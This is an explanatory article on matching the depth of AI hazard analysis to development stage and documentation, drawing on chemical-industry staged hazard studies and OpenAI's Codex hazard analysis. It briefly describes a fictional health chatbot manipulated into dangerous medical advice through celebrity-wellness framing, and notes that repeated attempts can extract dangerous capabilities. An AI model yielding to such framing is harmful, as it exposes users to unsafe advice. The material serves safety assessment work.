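# Matching the depth of AI hazard analysis to development stage and documentation

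## Hazard analysis, development stage and documentation

Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, along with their causes, consequences and safeguards. Engineers in the chemical, aviation, nuclear and defence industries have practised it for decades, mostly before a system goes into use, and people who build or review artificial intelligence (AI) now borrow their methods. An analysis is deeper when the analysts divide the system more finely, search it more systematically and demand more evidence. It can range from an afternoon's discussion of a product idea to a months-long examination of every component. How deep an analysis is worth doing depends largely on how far along the system is in development and how well it is documented.

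### Hazard, harm, risk and safeguard

A hazard is a condition of a system that can, in some circumstances, lead to harm, meaning injury, loss or damage. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a classifier that examines images of skin for signs of cancer. The hazard is that its training data do not properly represent some groups of people. When someone uses the classifier on non-white skin, it is more likely to miss a cancer or call it benign, and the harm is that a patient goes untreated. The hazard is still present when a clinic sees only patients whom the data represent well, but it harms nobody there. A safeguard stops a hazard from leading to harm or limits the damage. Safeguards for the classifier might include adding more images of darker skin to the training set, or requiring a dermatologist to examine every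 patient whom the data represent poorly.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A well-controlled hazard can therefore carry very little risk, as the University of Warwick's *Hazard Identification* notes of ordinary workplaces. Khlaaf rates severity on four levels, from minor to catastrophic (which includes death and permanent total disability), and frequency on five, from improbable to frequent. The skin classifier scores 2B, critical in severity and probable in frequency.

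Severity is easier to score than likelihood. Pilkington observes in *How to Assess Hazards*, an article for chemical engineers, that teams assign severity without trouble and then argue at length over likelihood. Likelihood is even harder to estimate for machine learning. Khlaaf treats the probability of failure in AI systems as an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. A team can therefore often judge from a one-page proposal how bad the worst outcome would be, long before anyone can estimate how often to expect it.

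### What a review produces, and for whom

The main product of a hazard review before deployment is a list of hazards, which defence engineers call a hazard log and chemical engineers a hazard register. Each row of Khlaaf's template contains the hazard's source, a description, the event that triggers it, the people involved, the potential effects, a risk score, the recommended mitigations and a second score for the risk that remains after them. ASEMS's *Preliminary Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2022), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online guidance on safety in equipment projects, also requires analysts to record which version of each document they worked from, what approach they took and whom they consulted. Without the version numbers, a later reader cannot tell which system the analysts assessed.

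Designers use the hazard list to choose between options and to set safety requirements while the design is still easy to change. Managers use it to estimate how much more safety work the project needs. Some risk will remain, and somebody has to accept or refuse it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) assigns this decision to a "risk owner", the person or body that answers for the system. The list is also used in the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. After release, staff who face an incident can look up the known hazard and the measure that contains it.

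### Stage, documentation and severity

Three properties of a system affect how deep its hazard analysis should go, and people often infer one from another. The first is development stage, which runs from concept through prototype, defined design and release candidate (a version its makers propose to release) to in service and receiving updates. The second is documentation maturity, which is how complete, detailed and current the written description of the system and its intended use is. The third is the severity of what could go wrong, which depends mostly on what people do with the system and much less on its engineering.

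AI products with many users often have no good written description. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports incomplete documentation for more than half the repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for sharing AI models. It also finds that few system cards (the documents in which developers describe a released AI system) include a running record of failures and fixes. For example, a company's support chatbot might have run for two years on a model that the supplier has replaced twice, while the only written description dates from the launch. An analyst would have to start almost from nothing, even though the system is at the latest possible stage.

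A safety requirement can also be specific enough to analyse early in development. Khlaaf quotes a requirement that an automated car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or turn at more than two metres per second squared. Engineers can write this requirement before they have a prototype that changes lanes, and analysts can immediately start looking for what might cause a violation.

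The severity of a system's possible harms does not depend on its development stage or on how much documentation it has. A model that recommends insulin doses could cause deaths, and this is already clear when the model is only a one-page proposal. A film recommender with ten years of service and extensive documentation may never do anything worse than waste a user's time.

### Which documents answer which questions

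An analyst can only examine what someone has written down or is willing to explain. The documents for an AI system tend to appear in a rough order, though many systems never have all of them.

| Document | Stage at which it usually appears | Questions it lets an analyst answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intended-use statement | Concept | Who will use the system, on whom, and for which decisions? How bad is the worst error? Which uses do the makers exclude? |
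| Operational design domain | Concept in outline, defined design in full | In which conditions must the system work? What happens when it leaves them? |
| Data description | Prototype | Where did the data come from? Which people, languages or situations do they cover thinly? |
| Architecture description | Defined design | What surrounds the model? What passes between the parts, and where could a safeguard sit? |
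| Evaluation report | Release candidate | How often does the system fail, on which inputs, and under what test conditions? |
| Operating instructions | Release candidate | What must people do? Can they notice an error in time, and can they stop the system? |
| Change log | In service | What differs from the version that the analysts examined? Which hazards have come to light since? |

The intended-use statement comes first because people easily miss the hazards of a task they have not clearly defined. Safety advisers in other fields know this problem well, and Leathley (2025) warns of it in *Risk Assessment*.

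The operational design domain specifies the conditions in which a system is meant to work. The term comes from automated driving, where a car suitable for a motorway in clear weather may be unfit for city streets or snow. Khlaaf extends it to AI in general, with categories for the application, the people involved, how a hazard arises (for example, through training data or an interface), protected characteristics such as race and age, and the assets at stake. Analysts then work through the combinations. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model without such a boundary, because it has too many possible applications. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying "vehicles" in general. For a model with many uses, Khlaaf proposes assessing each intended use separately. This makes the task manageable,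 but it shifts much of the work to whoever deploys the model and helps little with unintended uses.

Architecture descriptions of AI systems are often too narrow. Sidhpurwala and colleagues complain that most system cards focus on the model and omit the software around it. In an assistant that answers questions from a company's files, the risk often depends on who has access to the file store, and an analyst who has only a description of the model would miss that risk.

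Even with a complete architecture description, nobody can work out what a neural network will do, for the reason Khlaaf gives, whereas an engineer can work out what a pump will do from its drawings. The analyst therefore depends on the evaluation report, which arrives late. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes the information developers gather through their own tests from what they learn through third-party testing and outside use. Before release, there is usually a good deal of evidence from the developers themselves, some from third parties, and hardly any from ordinary use.

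Change logs matter once the system is in service. Sidhpurwala and colleagues use a fictional health chatbot to show what a good change log contains. Users discover that they can get dangerous medical advice from the chatbot by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developers tighten a safety filter, add an instruction to the chatbot and publish version 1.3 of its card, with an entry that lists the hazard, the altered components and the revised parts of the documentation. An analyst could tell from that entry which rows of the old analysis to reopen. The entry for version 1.2 is less satisfactory. It records that the developers adjusted model parameters to make the chatbot faster and that the change affected no safety components. Changing a model's parameters may alter its answers, so an analyst would want to see a test before accepting the second claim.

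### Screening methods and detailed methods

A screening method is a quick, broad analysis that needs little design detail and shows where closer analysis is needed. Preliminary hazard analysis, for example, uses a concept to list hazards, their likely causes and severity, and first safeguards. In the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), another screening method, a team uses prompt words to ask "what if" questions about a system. A detailed method examines a described design element by element. The best known are the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which looks for deviations from the design's intent; failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which looks for component failures; and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe commands and feedback.

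*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a full enumeration of the possible harms from AI systems as intractable because there are so many pathways to them. Analysts therefore need screening to help them decide where to focus their effort.

The two families of methods differ partly in their sources of knowledge. ASEMS's *HAZOP* lists as a drawback that the method requires detailed design and operational information, which projects often lack. ASEMS's *SWIFT* recommends its technique for any stage of the life cycle, although it gives the same reference documents as for HAZOP and adds that better documents make for a better study. These two positions are compatible because a SWIFT team without the documents can still look at whole systems and draw on what its members know, whereas a HAZOP team has no parts to go through. When a team relies on memory, however, a question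 nobody thinks of leaves no record, and a later reviewer has no formal structure against which to check for gaps.

### Two ways to get the depth wrong

One mistake is to fill a detailed worksheet with guesses. Pilkington often sees this in chemical projects, where companies under time pressure hold the HAZOP before the design is mature. The meeting then turns into a design review, produces many changes and may have to be repeated. On one project, the engineers could not solve a problem and decided to leave it for the HAZOP, where it took up a lot of time and came back to them as a recommendation.

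In the AI equivalent, a team might fill in a detailed worksheet for a chatbot that exists only as a few slides. One row covers the failure of the filter on the model's answers, but nobody has decided yet whether the chatbot will have a filter. The team therefore guesses at a cause and at a consequence that depends on it, then lists as a safeguard a component that the designers may drop next month. The finished worksheet looks just like one based on evidence. ASEMS's *SMP05. Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2021) warns that a team without enough knowledge of the system and its use will probably miss important hazards or log unrealistic ones, and that such errors are hard to correct once designers have built on them. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety documents that merely confirm a decision, and a worksheet filled with guesses can become such a document even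 if nobody intends it.

The opposite mistake is to run a quick screen and never follow it up. In the Ministry of Defence's procedures, the preliminary analysis is in principle done once, and a continuing analysis then confirms and extends it in more detail as the design develops. Without the continuing analysis, the project has only a list of first impressions, made before anyone knew what the system would contain. ASEMS allows a project to rely on a checklist alone only for standard installations whose hazards have already been studied in more detail elsewhere, and few AI systems could meet that condition. The same guidance warns that a lack of systematic analysis can lead to an "illusion of safety" and missed chances to remove a hazard while the options are still open.

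An early hazard screen that was never followed up is probably easier to catch than guesses in a detailed worksheet. The screen's date and inputs show that it precedes the design, but the guesses are hard to detect unless the analysts note what each entry is based on.

### When severity demands more than the documents support

ASEMS advises a SWIFT leader to divide the system into smaller sections, and to consider a HAZOP for them, where the potential consequences are severe or the system is very complex. This advice does not depend on whether the documents for a HAZOP exist, but ASEMS also tells projects to consider the available information when choosing their methods. The two pieces of advice agree for most equipment but conflict for the insulin proposal, because possible deaths call for a detailed analysis and a single page cannot support one. A detailed worksheet would be the guesswork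 already described, while a screen alone would provide only a first impression of a lethal hazard. The people responsible can wait, restrict the use, or gather evidence, and they will often combine these.

Waiting means postponing the decision that needs the detailed analysis, usually the decision to release, until a design description exists. This can harm safety as well as business. Pilkington recounts that Imperial Chemical Industries, which developed HAZOP, learned that when a study is held too late, the design is already frozen and there is little room for safer alternatives. That is a reason to carry out the screen immediately while postponing the detailed study and the release.

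Restricting how a model is used reduces what analysts have to cover. The insulin model might at first be used only for adult hospital patients, with a fixed maximum dose and a nurse who sees the model's suggestion and makes the decision. Analysts can examine the dose limit thoroughly even if the model itself remains opaque. However, a restriction helps only to the extent that it is enforced, and stating it in the terms of use does very little to enforce it.

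One of the stated aims of a HAZOP is to identify the cases the team cannot decide immediately and to settle what information it needs, so a worksheet can legitimately include an open question with a name and a date beside it. Some of the missing information can come from people who know the system. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), the analysts collect details from those who know the system's design and deployment in depth before they model it. Other questions require tests, including tests of unusual inputs at the edge of the intended conditions. A trial with real patients would supply the best evidence but would also expose those patients to the hazard, so it should run only with a restriction on use in place.

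None of this is likely to yield a firm probability for a model's rarer failures. Feakins and colleagues leave the remaining risk to the risk owner, who either accepts it or commits more resources to reducing it. They expect the developers to document every action they have taken so far.

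## The staged hazard studies of the chemical industry

Chemical engineers have long had to time their hazard analyses carefully, because a plant is expensive to alter once it is built. To avoid holding a study too early or too late, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) began in about 1970 to run six hazard studies over the course of a project. Each was tied to a stage of the project and limited to what engineers could know by then.

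Another argument for several studies is that later ones can find hazardous events that earlier ones missed. Pilkington supposes that one study finds 95% of a plant's hazardous events. If a second study had the same chance of finding each remaining event, both would miss only 0.25%. The real gain is smaller because, as Pilkington points out, the remaining events are the hard ones to find. ICI dealt with this by making the method more rigorous at each stage.

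### Studies 0 to 7

Crawley's *Identification of Hazards*, a set of teaching notes for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, describes the current series, which adds Studies 0 and 7 to ICI's original six.

| Study | Timing | Purpose | Effort on a large project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Inherent safety | The earliest idea, during research | Choose a process that avoids hazards instead of controlling them | No figure |
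| 1. Concept | Well before the company approves the project | Find any problem serious enough to stop the project | A few person-months |
| 2. Project development | Before approval | Assess the major hazards and design in the main safety features | Up to a person-year, or more with a safety case |
| 3. Detailed design | At approval, before the design freeze | Check that the plant will start, run and shut down safely | Possibly several person-years, spread over a few years |
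| 4. Construction | After the design freeze | Check that the builders follow the design and that nobody misses a modification | As much as the project needs |
| 5. Commissioning | Before start-up | Check that instructions, training and safety equipment are ready | No figure |
| 6. After start-up | After a year of operation | Learn what went well and badly, for use in later designs | No figure |
| 7. Demolition | End of the plant's life | Plan how to clean, dismantle and dispose of the plant safely | No figure |

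The effort figures are rough, and Crawley warns that no firm rules exist, but the increase from study 1 to study 3 is large. It follows the decisions that the studies support. After study 1 the company decides whether the concept can become a project, after study 2 whether detailed design can begin, and after study 3 whether construction can begin. A company that drew up a detailed design for an unworkable concept would waste both the design and the study of it.

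Study 0 needs very little documentation. Pilkington recalls that staff in the pharmaceutical industry compared the proposed chemistry with a list of hazardous chemicals and reactions, and asked the chemists for another route if they found a match. Sometimes there was no other route, or the safer one cost more or yielded less. The approach goes back to a 1978 article by the safety engineer Trevor Kletz, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Kletz advised replacing a hazardous substance, using less of it, using it in a milder form, or simplifying the process so that people have fewer chances to make mistakes.

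Pilkington considers study 2 perhaps the most critical, because it is the last good opportunity to influence the design. It is usually a hazard identification study, or HAZID. The team divides the plant into its main items of equipment, considers the worst outcome for each, works out which events could lead to it, and lists measures to prevent them. HAZOP, which belongs to study 3, works in the other direction, from causes inside the process to their consequences. Crawley finds that HAZOP tends to identify problems that might occur once in 10 to 100 years, while HAZID is better at finding major accidents that might occur less than once in 1,000 years. If the team has done study 2 well, the HAZOP should produce few surprises.

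### Choosing a method by stage and documents

In its *Guidelines for Hazard Evaluation Procedures*, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, gives the general rule that the choice of method depends on what information can exist at the project's stage and how far analysts can trust the documents. The book is the primary reference in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Chemical Process Hazards Analysis* (2004).

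A team cannot run a HAZOP on a process that is still a concept, however dangerous the chemicals are, because the process has no piping and instrument diagram, the drawing that shows a plant's pipes, valves, instruments and controls. A thirty-year-old plant does have a diagram, but fitters may have moved pipes since anyone last corrected it. The Center warns that people may treat results based on outdated drawings as valid. New drawings can also be misleading. One of Crawley's diagrams appears to show a connection between two valves that does not physically exist, and Crawley suggests that a HAZOP team might record an action to check this.

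In the United States, the federal process safety rule also requires a company to have up-to-date written information about its chemicals and equipment before it starts the hazard analysis, although it may develop the information about process technology during the analysis. According to guidance from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the required information includes piping and instrument diagrams, safe limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure, and an evaluation of what happens outside those limits.

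Old hazard studies need the same scrutiny as old drawings. NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, warns in the 2022 edition of its *Hazard Identification* guidance that a hazard missing from an earlier study may still be present at the facility. The earlier team may have done poor work or dismissed the hazard on a wrong assumption, or the facility may have changed since.

The guidance from NOPSEMA, Crawley and Pilkington suggests roughly the following match between methods and available detail.

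| Available detail | Usual stage | Suitable methods | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended process, main materials, possible site | Concept | Checklist, preliminary hazard analysis, coarse HAZID | Identifies kinds of hazard but few specific failures |
| Flow diagram, main equipment, rough layout | Project development | HAZID, what-if analysis, SWIFT | Cannot examine individual valves and instruments |
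| Piping and instrument diagrams, description of the controls | Detailed design | HAZOP, or FMEA for control equipment | Slow, and HAZOP can miss interactions between sections |
| Written operating steps | Construction to start-up | What-if analysis or task analysis of each step | Covers only the tasks that someone has described |
| Corrected drawings, incident and change records | Operation | Update of the original study, creeping-change study | Depends on records that match the plant |

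NOPSEMA also allows a "coarse HAZOP" at the concept stage, which must mean applying the guide words to large blocks of the process. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Integration of Hazard Analyses* (2020) uses a "graded approach" that considers the size of a facility's hazards and the facility's importance to safety, as well as its life-cycle stage.

### How the methods work, from checklist to HAZOP

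In a checklist analysis, an analyst compares the system with a list of known hazards or requirements and notes where it falls short. A checklist for a plant's location, for example, might ask about nearby housing and the capacity of the drains. The method works at any stage and lets the analyst draw on other people's experience, but it cannot find hazards that aren't on the list. NOPSEMA's *Hazard Identification* (2025) recommends checklists only as a final check after other studies.

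In a what-if analysis, a team asks what would happen if something went wrong. Pilkington gives the example of a batch process step in which an operator adds 100 kg of powder to a reactor containing 500 litres of liquid. The team might ask what happens if the operator adds twice as much powder, if the operator adds the wrong powder, or if the reactor is empty. For each question, the team works out the consequences, checks the existing controls and recommends others if necessary. Pilkington finds that people engage with this more readily than with HAZOP, and uses HAZOP's guide words to help come up with questions. NOPSEMA considers what-if analysis generally less detailed than HAZOP but better at revealing interactions between different parts of a plant.

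Preliminary hazard analysis is more orderly. Analysts go through the materials, energy sources or functions that could cause harm and fill in a table row for each, from likely causes to a first safeguard. In *Hazard Analysis Technique Selection*, Curran (2016) draws on the Center's book to describe an early technique of this type, which takes one or two experienced analysts 5 to 17 days. They reason from the general characteristics of the process because the specific information does not exist yet.

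HAZOP requires a team, a facilitator and a scribe. Crawley teaches it with a petrol pump:

1. The team selects a "node", a section of line in which the main conditions do not change. Here it is the hose.
2. The designer explains the intent, which is to deliver petrol to the car at about 25 litres a minute.
3. The team combines a parameter (flow) with a guide word ("no") to get a deviation: no petrol reaches the car.
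4. It looks for causes, such as a closed valve in the nozzle, and for consequences, such as an overheated pump.
5. It notes the existing protective systems, and the scribe records any action and who must take it.
6. The team repeats this with the other guide words. "More" flow might mean that a distracted driver overfills the tank and the spilt petrol catches fire.
7. The facilitator marks the line on the drawing with a highlighter pen, and the team moves to the next one.

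In Crawley's sample discussion, the designer says the nozzle valve closes automatically when the tank is full. Another participant objects that users have overridden it before, and the forecourt attendant worries that the spilt petrol will overload the drains. The designer and the attendant agree to investigate. The team does not redesign anything in the meeting, because that would distract it from finding problems. Crawley allows two to three hours for each major piece of equipment and at most six hours a day. Only about 20% of the points raised need action, but about half the team must examine any resulting design change in the same way.

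These steps show why HAZOP needs a finished piping and instrument diagram. The team cannot choose a node until it can see where one section ends and the next begins. Crawley's worksheet gives nine causes for "no flow", including a blocked strainer, a failed hose and a blocked vent on the storage tank. The team can find these causes systematically only if it knows the design has a strainer, a hose and a vent. It also needs to know which protective systems the design includes. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering therefore rules out a HAZOP without such diagrams or a control philosophy (a description of how the plant's controls should work). It recommends one HAZOP at the end of the front-end design and another at the end of detailed engineering.

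Crawley notes that teams can extend HAZOP from pipes to procedures and computer systems by changing the parameters and guide words. For batch processes, Crawley suggests guide words such as "too early", "too late", "incomplete" and "wrong order", which would also suit many office tasks.

### Illustration: a hospital assistant known from one page

Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant to draft discharge summaries, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital, which medicines the patient should take and what still needs to be done. The only document is a one-page concept in which a language model reads the patient's electronic record and writes a draft, and a hospital doctor checks and signs it.

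One page is enough for a preliminary hazard analysis. Three of its rows might look like this, with severity on the four-level scale that Khlaaf uses:

| Hazard | Likely causes | Worst effect | Severity | First safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The draft can list a wrong medicine or dose | The record contains old and new prescriptions; the model invents or confuses a detail | The family doctor restarts a blood thinner that the hospital stopped after a bleed, and the patient dies | Catastrophic | Copy the list from the prescribing system so that the model never writes it |
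| The draft can omit a test result that is still pending | The result arrives after the model writes the draft; the notes mention the test only briefly | Nobody acts on an abnormal blood test, and the patient returns with serious kidney damage | Critical | Show the doctor a separate list of pending tests |
| A doctor can sign a draft without checking it | Time pressure; earlier drafts were usually correct | Any error in the draft reaches the family doctor, including a fatal one | Catastrophic | Require separate confirmation of medicines and follow-up |

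The analysts leave out likelihood because there is no model to test and no doctor has used the assistant, but the table can still change the design. Copying the medicines list from the prescribing system applies Kletz's advice to text, because a model that does not write the list cannot get it wrong. This change takes almost no work at this stage, but it would be troublesome once programmers had built the assistant around a single block of generated text. Some hazard remains because the prescribing system may itself be wrong.

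A HAZOP team could also write some good questions from the one-page concept, but it could not answer them.

| Guide word | Deviation | What the team would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| No | No medicines list reaches the assistant | Which system supplies the list? Does the assistant then stop, leave a gap or guess from the notes? |
| More | The record is longer than the model can read at once | Which parts does the assistant leave out, and does it tell the doctor? |
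| Other than | The assistant opens another patient's record | How does it match patients to records, and what checks the match? |
| Too early | The assistant writes the draft before the final ward round | What starts the drafting, and does a later note start it again? |
| Reverse | Text from the draft goes back into the patient's record | Can the assistant write to the record, and could it later treat its own mistake as a fact? |

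The team can imagine a harmful consequence for each deviation, but it cannot identify the actual causes or protective systems because nobody has chosen the components or the connections between them. The designers can use the questions as a list of decisions to make. The HAZOP should wait for an architecture description that shows what passes between the record, the model, the doctor and the finished letter.

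### Changes, revalidation and creeping change

Once engineers freeze a design, the hazard studies describe a particular plant, and later modifications can make them wrong. Management of change is the procedure that decides how much new review a modification needs. The U.S. Department of Energy lists four reasons to start it:

- Someone proposes a change in materials or operations that would exceed the hazards covered by the analysis.
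- A change to the controls could increase the risk or make a safeguard less reliable.
- Staff discover that the earlier analysis was inadequate, for example because it does not match the facility.
- A modification alters the scope, starting conditions or assumptions of the analysis.

The facility can then abandon the change, adapt it to fit the existing analysis, or revise the analysis. Extending the discharge assistant to a children's ward would fall under the first reason, and removing the separate confirmation of medicines would fall under the second. If staff learned that the "live" medicines list was a copy from the previous night, the hospital would have to reopen the analysis even though nobody had changed anything.

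For the new review, Pilkington recommends returning to the original assessment, redoing it with the same method, and then updating the hazard register. NOPSEMA calls for a review before a change takes effect, after a major accident or dangerous occurrence, when someone finds a weakness in a control measure, and at set intervals.

The American process safety rule requires a periodic review of the hazard assessment, called revalidation, at least every five years. Changes that are acceptable individually may interact, and separate change reviews can miss this. Crawley suggests repeating all or part of study 3 after some years, because accumulated modifications may have invalidated the original design intent. According to Pilkington, companies with many changes to review often redo the whole assessment, at great expense. Updating the assessment after every change would make revalidation much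 easier.

Management of change works only if someone recognises a change. *Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology* (Goff and Holroyd, 2017) addresses the small, gradual changes that nobody reviews. One of its examples is the British military aircraft that exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Fuel leaks had increased fourfold since 1983, to around 40 a year, but people regarded leaks on old aircraft as inevitable and nobody analysed the trend. At BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005, temporary trailers for maintenance workers had stood near hazardous equipment during shutdowns for 30 years, and nobody had questioned the practice.

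Goff and Holroyd's creeping-change study is a quick screening exercise in which a team of managers, engineers, operators and maintenance staff discusses keywords on equipment, processes, the workforce and ageing. One-day pilots took place at a gas-fired power station, an onshore gas terminal and an offshore gas storage facility. At the power station, the team examined an ageing steam system that staff now used more often than its designers had intended. Across the sites, the teams found that one study had stalled because the person responsible had moved to another post, and that piping and instrument diagrams were hard to keep up to date. The gas terminal had recently updated its HAZOP, yet the team there still found problems caused by changes made to solve earlier problems.

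The organisers stopped scoring severity and frequency after two pilots because the scores added little. They also found that the method worked better on a whole site or a large section than on a simple piece of equipment. The trials showed that a recent HAZOP does not rule out creeping change. However, there were three short trials with one company and no comparison method, so they cannot show how many of the problems an ordinary review would have found.

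The discharge assistant could change in similar ways. Someone might reword the model's instructions to make the letters shorter, a ward might start recording allergies in a different field, and doctors might gradually stop comparing the drafts with the record. The people involved might not see any of these as a modification. A yearly discussion with the doctors and clerks who use the assistant might uncover such changes, if staff felt free to admit that they no longer read every draft.

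### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

ICI's series relies on a design freeze between studies 3 and 4. Engineers complete the drawings, examine them and then build the plant. For an AI model, training is the closest equivalent to construction, and developers cannot study the model's behaviour in detail beforehand. If a later study finds a serious problem, developers may need to train the model further, which produces a different model that needs more testing.

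An AI model's design also stays frozen for less time than a chemical plant's. Revalidating a hazard analysis every five years makes sense for a plant that changes slowly and has a working procedure for handling changes in between. A hospital that uses a supplier's model may receive several new versions in that time, and each could alter the model's drafts in every ward at once. The hospital would need to review its analysis when new versions are released as well as on set dates. US medical device regulators can approve some planned changes in advance, but the maker must still be able to say what will change.

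A HAZOP team also gets its parameters from the known physics of the plant. A short list such as flow, pressure, temperature and level covers most of what can go wrong inside a pipe, and nobody has a comparable list for a language model. The team can examine the connections around the model and ask what happens if it produces a wrong draft. The hospital has to run tests to find out how often the model produces one, and from which kinds of record.

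## OpenAI's Codex: analysing a model that has no specification

In 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a language model that writes code from a description in ordinary English. OpenAI built it by taking a GPT model, which learns to continue text, and training it further on public code from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. Later versions powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gave the main findings of a hazard analysis by OpenAI staff. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) then gave the method and a sample worksheet. The analysis is now historical, since Codex worked best on a single function, whereas coding models in 2026 can work for hours on programs that span many files.

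### Capability tests in place of a specification

A HAZOP needs a stated design intent, and Codex had none. It was trained to continue code as the programmers on GitHub would have, whether well or badly, and no document listed the programs it could write or the ways it would fail.

Khlaaf and colleagues therefore tested what the model could do before they assessed its risks. They concede that this order may seem odd, but argue that any risk assessment relies on some knowledge, often unstated, of a system's abilities, limits and failures, and nobody yet had that knowledge of large language models. The test results had to take the place of a specification. They are a weaker basis because they cover only the requests that somebody made and can't establish, as a specification would, what the system should do in untested conditions.

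Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each problem describes a function to write and has automatic tests of the answer, 7.7 on average. They wrote the problems by hand because Codex's training data might have included solutions to published ones. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, it produced at least one correct answer for 70.2%.

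To estimate the success rate for *k* attempts, the researchers generated *n* = 200 answers to each problem, counted the *c* answers that passed the tests, and averaged this quantity over all the problems:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that a random selection of *k* answers contains no correct one. If only 2 of the 200 answers are correct, the chance of success is 1% with one attempt but about 75% with 100. In a hazard analysis, a developer who tests a dangerous skill with a single attempt may therefore rate it as improbable, even though a malicious user who keeps trying and can recognise a working answer would probably get one.

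### What Codex could and could not do

Existing measures of code, such as the number of separate paths through a program, describe the model's output. Khlaaf and colleagues wanted to know how demanding a request the model could handle, so they adapted attributes that engineers use to grade formal specifications.

| Attribute | What the request demands | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependent variables | Keep track of quantities that affect one another | Encouraging with two or three variables; trouble with four or more, even in short requests |
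| Reasoning over time | Ensure that an error never occurs, or that the program eventually finishes | Fairly good on short, narrow requests; wrong or no output on complex, unusual ones |
| Concurrency | Coordinate processes that run at the same time | Poor at every level of difficulty |
| Nondeterminism | Write programs whose output can vary for the same input | Good on small tasks such as random numbers; useful routine code for machine learning |
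| Program architecture | Divide a high-level request among several modules | Struggled beyond one function or module |
| Information flow | Stop secret inputs from affecting public outputs | Beyond its abilities; the researchers found it hard even to devise a test |

Chen and colleagues give an example of Codex mishandling variables. Codex was asked for a function that adds 3 to *y*, subtracts 4 from both *x* and *w*, and returns the product of *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. The function it wrote left *w* unchanged and returned only the product of *z* and *w*.

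The researchers also measured how performance fell as requests grew longer. They wrote 13 simple instructions, such as "convert the string to lowercase", and chained them into longer requests. Each added instruction cut the pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three, so four extra instructions would cut it by a factor of 16 to 81. By contrast, a human programmer who can chain two such steps can usually chain six.

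The chained instructions gave a clear numerical result, but the findings in the table are based on experts' interpretations of the outputs, and Khlaaf and colleagues give no pass rates for them. They also report that whether an answer was correct often depended on one word in the request. Chen and colleagues say in their main text that Codex struggles with high-level requests, but in an appendix they say it has "preliminary capabilities" to solve them consistently. An analyst could reach quite different scores for some hazards depending on which description they used.

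### The worksheet and its scores

Once it had the test results, the team looked for hazards from six sources: applications, alignment (whether the model does what its user intends), system design, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. Khlaaf and colleagues recommend a team with backgrounds in safety, policy, security, engineering and law for this work. They analysed Codex as customers would use it through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to a model and receive its answers.

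They took their severity and probability scales from a US military safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, but found its definitions of harm too narrow for a language model. They added four kinds of loss:

- direct harm, which includes physical and psychological injury, damage to property and infringement of human rights
- incitement, manipulation or radicalisation
- discriminatory harm, for example from hidden bias in a tool that evaluates loan applicants
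- consequential error, where false information leads people or institutions to make damaging decisions

The last category excludes harmless mistakes, such as a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating. The team had too little data for numerical probabilities, so they chose a probability level on the basis of the capability tests. Each combination of severity and probability leads to one of four decisions:

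| | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic (1)** | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Accept after review |
| **Critical (2)** | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Accept after review |
| **Major (3)** | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Accept after review | Accept after review |
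| **Minor (4)** | Accept after review | Accept after review | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The published worksheet has three sample entries, simplified here:

| Hazard | Possible effect | Score | Controls | Score with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex helps someone build an aerospace or weapons system | Deaths of civilians and military personnel | 1E | Limit the number of requests and the generation of helper functions | 3E |
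| Codex writes code that encodes bias | An application misgenders people or reinforces stereotypes | 2B | Usage policies, blocked outputs, documentation, better training data | 2C |
| Codex continues faulty code with more faults | Vulnerable software exposes its users' data | 2B | Code-analysis tools, targeted training, documentation | 2C |

The controls move the bias and faulty-code entries from the "stop and fix" band to a level that senior managers may accept or reject. They lower the severity of the weapons entry from catastrophic to major and leave its probability at the lowest level. The lower severity is hard to justify, because a limit on requests might make a weapon harder to build but would not make a finished weapon less deadly. The change makes no practical difference, since 1E and 3E lead to the same decision. Khlaaf and colleagues admit that how much each control helps remains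 an open question, so the scores in the last column are forecasts.

### Pressing hazards and proposed controls

Khlaaf and colleagues describe the hazards they considered most pressing but do not rank them. One is over-reliance, which they call "falling asleep at the wheel", where a programmer accepts code that looks right and misses an error that a manual check would have caught. Others include insecure or biased code, unclear liability for copied code, and the loss of programming jobs.

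The evidence for some of these hazards was quite strong. Chen and colleagues collected about 30,000 samples of code that Codex wrote to create encryption keys. A significant fraction used settings that experts agree are unsafe, and larger models were not clearly better. When they asked Codex for a function that classifies people by gender, it often wrote code that allowed for only two.

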